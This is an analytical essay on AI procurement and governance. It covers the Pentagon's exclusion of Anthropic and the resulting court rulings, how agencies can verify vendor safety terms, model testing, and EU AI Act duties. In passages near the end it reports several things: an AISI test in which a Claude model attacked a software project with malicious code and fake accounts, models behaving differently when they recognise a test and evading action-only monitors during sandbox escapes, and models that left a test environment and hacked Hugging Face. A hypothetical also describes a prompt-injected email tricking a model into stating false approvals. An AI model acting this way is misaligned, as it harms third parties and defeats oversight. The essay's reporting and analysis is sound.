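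That wording covers contracts with resellers and platform companies as well as developers. A platform company that accepted the provision while its licence from Anthropic still contained the two prohibitions would have promised the Pentagon more than it had the right to deliver. The Pentagon could have left the company to resolve the conflict, but it negotiated with Anthropic, the only company that could change the policy. A benefits agency with a requirement about a model's training would have to negotiate with the developer too, and would probably have much more trouble getting it to take part.

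"Any lawful use" makes the law the only limit, so the developer no longer has a say in which lawful uses are too dangerous. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March.

### Why each side refused to give way

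Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, and mistakes could have grave consequences. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposals on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

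Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, it may be lawful to collect a person's public posts, purchases and movements, but a model that combines them for millions of people creates a new kind of surveillance. Anthropic also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Beyond these practical concerns, the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to a Reuters report in Defense News.

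The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo recommending the exclusion, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

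The Pentagon has a strong case that a commander should not have to call a supplier during an attack, and that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Its fear of sabotage had much less support, because deployed Claude models don't change on their own, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new one before using it. The government eventually conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

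Anthropic's case is also stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer is well placed to judge whether its model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and Pentagon engineers could test that judgment. It has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. But if the law lags behind the technology, someone has to set a limit until Congress acts, and under "any lawful use" terms, no one in the supply chain would do so.

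### From a contract dispute to an exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct companies to supply what it needs for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

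Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

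### Two statutes and two rulings

As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, which led to two cases. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", but they define that risk differently and require challenges to be filed in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
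| What that person or adversary might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

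In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which Congress had enacted to deal with attacks on military systems, and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon had also conceded procedural errors. Lin found nothing in the record showing which less intrusive measures officials had considered before ruling them out. An obvious alternative was simply to end the contract, since Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

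Judge Lin also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. She set aside the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, but rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. She treated the Pentagon's right to choose its AI suppliers as undisputed. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, had likewise argued in March that the government could stop buying from Anthropic whenever it wanted but could not bypass the procurement system Congress had built.

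The appeals court in Washington had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

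### What "manipulate" means

In September, a majority of Katsas and Rao rejected Anthropic's argument that section 4713 is about hostile states and other bad actors, so that a supplier must mean harm to count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definitions of "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". The majority based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks presents a risk whatever its motives, because it is controlling how the model operates and declining to allow some of its functions.

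Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the Act as a response to "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable a certain risk, not just a possible one. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the constitutional claims.

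The wording gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713, where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the other items don't require malice. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. An openly negotiated licence doesn't seem similar to any of these. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading.

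Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security. The majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" would seem to cover much commercial software, because it restricts what a customer may do with it. For example, if a program stops accepting new users once an agency has used its 500 licences, its maker has declined to allow a function. The Pentagon couldn't exclude the maker on that basis alone, because the secretary must also determine in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But courts defer heavily to such determinations, as the majority did here, so these conditions may do little to restrain a secretary who wants to exclude a company.

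CCIA, a technology trade association, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA supported Anthropic in the case, and its members sell to the government under their own licences. Its concern is still reasonable, because under the ruling a supplier that rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential can lose both its own contracts and its place in other companies' contracts.

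### Where the courts disagree, and where they may not

The two courts could both be right about their statutes, since one covers "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system and the other, more broadly, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. But their findings on the reason for the exclusion conflict. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon still signed an agreement with it in 2025, and acted against it only when the contract talks failed.

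Lin relied on the fact that the two prohibitions had been in force for about two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk, and that the Pentagon began to mention such a risk only after the argument became public. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the company's higher risk level.

The timing can't settle the matter, because Anthropic rejected the term and published its reasons on the same day. Michael's memo also names both the contract terms and the publicity. The government's lawyers said that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever the contract provided. Lin also reasoned that, if that was the danger, Anthropic could not have avoided the exclusion by accepting the Pentagon's term. This is a good objection to the claim that the dispute was purely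 contractual, since signing an "any lawful use" clause would hardly stop a supplier who was willing to secretly sabotage a model.

The courts also reached opposite conclusions about notice. Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to notify a supplier and hear its response before deciding, but the agency head can delay this for an urgent national security interest. The majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. According to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June. Anthropic complained that it should have heard about this sooner. The urgency is open to doubt because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

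On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending in November. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence of the court's willingness to rehear a case than of how it would interpret "manipulate". In the California case, an appeal against the judge's earlier temporary order was on hold in August, pending the decision in Washington.

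### How exclusion reaches lower tiers

The government needs a developer's consent to bind it with a flow-down clause, but it can exclude the developer as long as companies that want government work comply. Section 4713 lets an agency bar a supplier from its own contracts and from subcontracts for work performed for the agency. Anthropic didn't have to sign anything because the Pentagon instructed its contractors, who know which models they have licensed and could lose their own contracts.

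The broadest of the exclusion's several versions was Hegseth's post in February. It prohibited all commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude to write job advertisements. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and held that it exceeded the Pentagon's statutory powers. Congress imposed a nearly as broad exclusion on Huawei in Section 889, but no statute does the same to Anthropic.

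In the March memo ordering Claude's removal, the Pentagon's chief information officer also told officials to put the restriction into all current and future contracts with defence companies. In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower effect, saying the section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic "as a contractor or a subcontractor, for procurements involving national security systems". On that reading, the designation doesn't cover the shipbuilder's job advertisements or any other use where Anthropic isn't a supplier to such a procurement. The rules under section 3252 also don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to its contract.

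The surviving designation, under section 4713, is less clear in scope. MeriTalk describes it as stopping contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. If an engineer at the shipyard uses Claude to check calculations for a Navy vessel, the shipyard is using it on a defence contract, but Anthropic may not be a subcontractor, since it sold the shipyard the same subscription it sells everyone. Uncertainty about who counts as a subcontractor could help a developer avoid a safety clause, but it might also protect some of the developer's sales from an exclusion.

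Few contractors will want to test this. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That advice is sensible for a company with a large defence business and little reliance on Claude, but stopping entirely extends the exclusion well beyond its legal limits. The effect had already spread outside defence in the spring, when a partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

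The exclusion does not cover the whole government. Civilian agencies can buy Claude through GSA since Lin blocked the president's order, but defence contractors are barred from using it on work for the Pentagon. A contractor that serves both kinds of agency may need to run two models, or may choose to use one model for all its work because that is simpler.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If officials have followed his January order, every developer that has signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon since then has accepted "any lawful use" terms.

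OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", which suggests that the deal included some protection. He was angry and writing about his main competitor, so the memo is weak evidence of what the deal contained. The idea is still worth taking seriously, because a developer could accept a broad contract term and build its limits into the product, for instance with filters that check requests before the model answers.

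Enforcing the limit with a filter would only shift the conflict to the filter. If the filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can complain that it isn't getting the use it paid for. If the Pentagon can switch the filter off, the limit lasts only as long as officials want it. A filter would also struggle to limit surveillance, because a request to summarise a person's travel records looks much the same whether officials are investigating one person or a million.

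Some of the developers' staff disagreed with their employers' deals. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those who best understand the technology's dangers. Other developers may have learned that it is safer to keep their limits quiet or give them up. This is the most plausible way the exclusion could change companies' behavior, though there is little direct evidence of it so far.

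### Exclusion did not change the developer

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain but did not obtain Claude on the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept both prohibitions, and neither ruling requires it to drop them or to train its models differently. The Defense Production Act would have been a more direct way to obtain an unrestricted Claude, because under Hegseth's theory it would have compelled Anthropic to supply one. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act but did not, so no court had to decide whether it could override a developer's safety limits.

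An agency that wanted stricter safety practices would be in a similar position. It could keep a developer's model out of its contractors' products, but the developer could go on training models as before for everyone else. The developer might choose to change its practices to win back the business.

The supply chain laws would also work poorly for such an agency, even on the majority's broad reading. A developer that won't remove a safeguard is controlling what its product does and declining to allow a use, which Katsas and Rao held to be covered. But a developer that skips tests for dangerous abilities, or refuses to disclose the results, hasn't obviously manipulated anything. If the benefits agency tried to exclude it under section 4713, the developer could reply that its model does everything the agency asks.

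## Which safety requirements can anyone check?

An agency can enforce a safety term only if it can find out whether a supplier has broken it. The table shows who has the evidence in variant A, where the developer hosts the model.

| Requirement | Who holds the evidence | What the prime contractor can see | What the agency can test | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | The developer, in its storage and training records | The application maker's records of what the tool sends out | Its own settings and traffic | Whether the developer deletes prompts and keeps them out of training |
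| Securing systems | The developer and any outside assessor | Certificates and assessment reports | Its own accounts, and the tool's defences if the contract allows | How well the developer guards its own copies of the model |
| Testing, disclosure and behaviour of the model | The developer for its own tests; anyone with access for the model's answers | The letters and the model card | The letters, on cases it chooses | Results the developer hasn't published |
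| Training and release practices | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A prime contractor often knows little more about the developer than the agency does. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, prime contractors typically can't see or control an AI provider's training data, model architecture or development process. The law firm was writing about the March draft of GSA's clause, but the final version gave contractors no new way to inspect a developer's work.

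The agency has one crude way to test the ban on training. It could put a few invented claimants into its prompts, then ask the developer's next model about them. If the model correctly stated an invented claimant's income, the agency would have strong evidence of a breach. The agency would learn very little if the model failed to do so, because models can't repeat most of what they were trained on.

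Security is easier to verify where FedRAMP's assessors have already inspected the service. Training and release practices are the hardest to verify because the evidence is in the developer's internal records, and testing the finished product can't replace those records.

### What vendors tell cities

City governments have asked vendors about their AI for several years, with mixed results. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused basic requests. Some would not tell a city whether they would train on its data, whether their own training data contained copyrighted material, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups.

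Vendors occasionally lost a sale by refusing a city's request. One vendor told a city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The city's policy did not accept that answer and required an AI review before any purchase, so she turned the product down. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

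Vendors' answers did not always help. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for statistical measures of accuracy but didn't know which values were good enough. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give false information. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and most were large, so the average local government probably has less expertise than these did.

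San José's privacy staff had met the same reluctance from vendors. They invited other agencies to a meeting in November 2023, and about 50 took part (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*). The resulting GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies when it published a set of templates in March 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and it now has over 600. A vendor that might ignore one city's questions has more reason to answer when hundreds of possible customers ask them in the same words.

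One of the templates, a standard set of contract terms, requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick the terms they cared about most. The terms also don't cover every purchase, because employees can often get cheap or free AI tools without negotiating a contract.

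In the other main template, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, vendors describe what their product does, how they trained it and on what data. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two reviewers scored the answers on a one-to-three scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Sixteen vendors got the top score for explaining what their product was for. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods".

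Twenty-one of the 39 vendors reported no performance results. Most of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Others gave a number without explaining the test, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not have used the forms to compare two products.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and their answers help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors used them to advertise. They also feared that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they wrote, and one vendor described its methods as "our edge."

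Some vendors didn't have the information, because those that build on another company's model often can't find out what data went into it or under what licences. Several people suggested adding a list of common foundation models to the form so that vendors could tick one. The maker of the letter tool could therefore answer every question honestly without telling the agency anything about how the developer trained the model.

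The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states make fact sheets a condition for winning and renewing AI contracts. States would then receive more fact sheets and could reject the least informative ones, but application makers would still lack information that only the developer has. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that agencies use a FactSheet to start a conversation, then rely on audits, pilots and their own tests. An agency employee told them that one vendor had answered more openly because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'".

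Developers vary greatly in what they publish. In the *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford and other institutions, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose much more than most do and stay in business. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same developers had become more secretive. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

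### Testing before an agency buys

A buyer that can't rely on disclosure can test the product, ideally before paying for it. But the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study usually had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's paywalled system. Several city employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, because problems appeared only once the system was in use.

Federal agencies can get around this problem with USAi, a platform GSA launched in 2025. A GSA official said agencies can use it to try AI models before deciding what to buy, and CDO Magazine reports that they can also use it for security and risk reviews. According to GSA budget documents cited in GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, 15 pilot agencies were using the platform and a "substantial list" of others was waiting. It has been free, but GSA planned to start charging in the 2027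 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. A fee could discourage the small agencies that most need help with testing.

On 18 March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that measures the abilities and security of leading AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate models in the everyday work of USAi's users. The two agencies also plan guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. According to MeriTalk, CAISI's role includes choosing benchmarks and interpreting the results. That would help with the problem that troubled the privacy specialist.

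The agreement set out plans but included no test results. There seems to be no public account of a USAi test that led an agency to buy a model or turn one down. Agencies may have made such decisions privately, since an official who tries three models and picks one has no reason to announce the choice. But if the results stay private, developers can't respond to them and other agencies can't learn from them.

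The partners also want to speed up purchases, and GSA described the goal as helping agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely". Good tests can do that by giving officials confidence in a sound product. But a testing programme meant partly to encourage adoption may be slow to publish a result that would stop it. GSA could reduce this worry by publishing failures as well as successes.

USAi would also be of limited use for the letter tool, because a test of the model alone doesn't cover the application maker's instructions, filters and connections to the agency's documents. The benefits agency also has to test the finished tool, and GSA's AI clause lets the agency run its own benchmarks after purchase. Some cities have shown that a buyer can do this without the vendor's help. When one city bought a gunshot detection system, the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to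 measure performance, so city staff devised their own measures and monitored the system.

Many of the city employees thought testing was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues argue that the city should do it, because a vendor has little incentive to report bad results and the city knows better what its residents need. They are right about the incentives, but a small agency may not have anyone who can run the tests. A shared federal testing service makes more sense than asking hundreds of agencies to hire from the same small pool of experts.

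### What a test can miss

Tests work best on mistakes that happen often. If the model invents a legal ground in 1% of letters, a random sample of 300 letters will include at least one such mistake about 95% of the time. If it invents one in only 1 of every 10,000 letters, a sample of that size will include a mistake only about 3% of the time, yet an agency that sends a million letters a year would send about 100 letters with invented grounds. Testers can look for rare mistakes by choosing difficult cases, but they will find only the kinds they think of.

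A model may also behave differently in a test than in actual use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

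The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), shows that buyers who test a model by asking it questions can badly misjudge how it will act. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that the attack would be harmful.

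Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because their conduct had improved or because they recognised the test, and their behaviour alone can't show which.

This matters less for the accuracy of benefit letters, since a test letter can look exactly like a real one. The agency could take its test cases from old files and mix them with the day's work. It matters more for dangerous behaviour, because a realistic test would often have to put real people or systems at risk.

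Overseers have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

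The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. GSA's AI clause requires records of the steps an AI agent takes, so the agency sees roughly as much as the monitor that saw only actions. Those records would help staff reconstruct an ordinary mistake, such as a letter based on the wrong file. They would be much less useful for detecting a model that was hiding what it was doing, although nothing suggests that a model has had reason to do so in a letter-drafting tool.

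### A new model behind the benefit letters

Suppose the benefits agency tests the letter tool in January, and the developer replaces the model on 1 March. The new model writes clearer letters but is easier to trick. Caseworkers sometimes paste a claimant's email into the tool. The old model ignored any instruction in the email to state that the claim was approved, but the new one sometimes follows it.

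In variant A, the developer knows about the replacement first and may have measured the weakness before release. The application maker might learn of the change from a release note. If it had asked for a specific version, it would have to act when the developer retired that version. If it had asked for whichever version was newest, the new model could start writing letters without anyone at the application maker doing anything.

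The application maker sees no problem because it runs its usual checks on ordinary letters, which have improved. On 20 March another customer complains about a false approval. The application maker investigates and tells the prime contractor on 24 March. Under GSA's AI clause, the prime contractor then has seven days to notify the agency. The agency could hear about the weakness on 31 March, after sending letters from the new model for a month, even though the prime contractor met its deadline.

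The agency could discover the change sooner by sending the tool the same set of test cases every week. A sudden difference in the answers would suggest a new model, but only a test that included a trick email would reveal the weaker safeguard. Even with regular tests, small changes are hard to detect. If a replacement doubled the rate of some mistake from 1% to 2%, the agency would need to check about 2,300 letters from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Although a busy agency will produce that many letters during the clause's 30-day trial of a new model, someone would still have to check them.

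Zava recommends that private buyers, too, prioritize contract terms that tie a promised right to something they can test. This is sensible for the letter tool, because a notice that the developer has changed the model is of little use if the agency can't compare the two versions. Johnson and colleagues heard of similar unwelcome changes in cities, where vendors added AI features to software a city had already bought and then refused to let the city opt out.

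In variant B, the cloud company makes the new model available on its own servers, so it knows exactly when the change happened. If it offers both versions for a while, the application maker can compare them before switching. Either company could find the weakness by testing with trick emails. The two companies may never see the developer's own test results unless the developer publishes them or its licence with the cloud company requires it to share them.

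Variant C gives the agency the best chance of checking a replacement, even though the contracts don't bind the developer. The application maker can keep the old model for as long as it likes and test it against the new one. It can also calculate a fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if the file does. An agency with a right to inspect the server could compare fingerprints to confirm that the model is the one it tested in January.

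The fingerprint would not show whether a changed model was less safe. The application maker might weaken the safeguards, for instance by training the model further on old letters, and the developer would not be able to tell. If the developer later discovered a dangerous flaw in the old model, it could publish a warning, but it would have no list of the people who downloaded the file.

Under all three variants, the agency would struggle to find out whether the developer knew about the weakness before release. Suppose the developer had promised to disclose the results of its safety tests and left out the bad ones. The agency could prove that trick emails work on the new model, but it would need the developer's internal records, or an employee willing to talk, to prove that the developer had broken its promise.

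## Would legal duties on developers work better than contract terms?

A law can bind a model developer that has signed no contract, and it can let a regulator demand internal records that a buyer never sees. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that impose duties directly on developers. These laws cover more of a developer's conduct than procurement contracts do, but they give the benefits agency no quick remedy when its letter tool goes wrong.

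### The argument over governing by contract

The main argument for contracts is speed. The Federation of American Scientists calls contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool" that needs no new AI legislation. An agency can put a safety term into its next purchase, while a bill may take years or never pass. Cooperative purchasing can then spread the term, because other states and local governments can adopt a contract that one state has negotiated.

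A big enough buyer may also change what suppliers offer other customers. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other federal agency, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), its conditions can become de facto rules outside the military. Few buyers have that influence. In a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, the Federation found that the median contract was worth about $1 million, far too little to make a developer retrain its model.

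Critics doubt that contracts should set safety requirements at all. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) objects that contracts bind only the companies that sign them and lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Her main example is the agreement that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated in a few days. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive announced on social media that they had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. OpenAI had not published the full text or identified the type of contract, so outsiders could not tell whether the limits were enforceable.

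Defenders of contracts could argue that the public got a better term within days, faster than any legislature could have acted. But officials can remove a term just as fast. Hegseth's January memo gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. An essay in Lawfare argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. That overstates the difference somewhat, since some state AI contracts run for a decade or more, and the EU postponed a large part of its AI law before that part applied.

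Tillipman's point about enforcement matters less for the benefits agency. She is mainly concerned with developers that want to restrain the government, and in an ordinary federal dispute a contractor must usually keep working and claim money later. An agency enforcing a safety term has more power than the contractor because it can end the contract when it likes.

Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019) argues that agencies should recognise that buying a machine-learning system can be a policy decision. One of its examples is sentencing software that took gender into account. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the evidence suggested that the state had left that choice to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies should make such choices openly and give reasons. This would answer the complaint about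 private negotiation, but the agency would lose some of the speed that makes contracts attractive.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a developer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a "general-purpose AI model", its term for a foundation model, on the European market. The company has duties under Article 53 whether or not it has a government customer. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

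The developer must also give the companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The maker of the letter tool is therefore entitled to be told about the model's limitations, even if it is too small to negotiate for that in a contract.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. GSA's AI clause includes almost none of these duties.

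Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a flow-down clause. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who qualifies for public benefits. The maker of such a system and any company supplying a component must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added AI models to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines.

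Under this rule, a developer can't refuse such help just because its standard terms don't provide for it. But the two companies still have to agree on what is necessary, and a developer with thousands of customers will probably offer them all the same document.

The July amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, including Article 25(4):

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55, for new models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
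| Articles 53 and 55, for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The letter tool may never come under the high-risk rules. It drafts an explanation of a decision a caseworker has already made, which probably doesn't count as evaluating whether the claimant qualifies. The rules would apply if the agency used the tool to recommend the decision. Unless that happens, the application maker has to rely on Article 53.

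### How the Act treats open models

Under Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model, if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

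Developers can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer is disqualified if its licence requires commercial users to pay, or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it uses that data only for security.

In variant C, where the application maker runs a downloaded model, the law can therefore bind a developer that no contract would bind. If the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, its developer must test it and assess its dangers before giving it away. If the model is smaller, the application maker may get only what the developer chose to publish. The EU exemption is also easier to meet than GSA's exception for fully open models, because the EU lets a developer keep its training data and code private.

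Article 25(4) works poorly for variant C. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, except general-purpose models. If the letter tool were high-risk, its maker would seem to need a written agreement with the model's developer, which it has never contacted. A published licence might count as the agreement, but these licences rarely commit the developer to providing technical help.

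An application maker that trains the downloaded model further can become responsible for it as a developer. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training on a few thousand old benefit letters would use a tiny fraction of that.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If talks fail, it can demand information, evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of $14 billion, 3% would be $420 million, about four times the most Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon agreement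 in a year.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the office's approach before August very cooperative.

The first serious test concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents.

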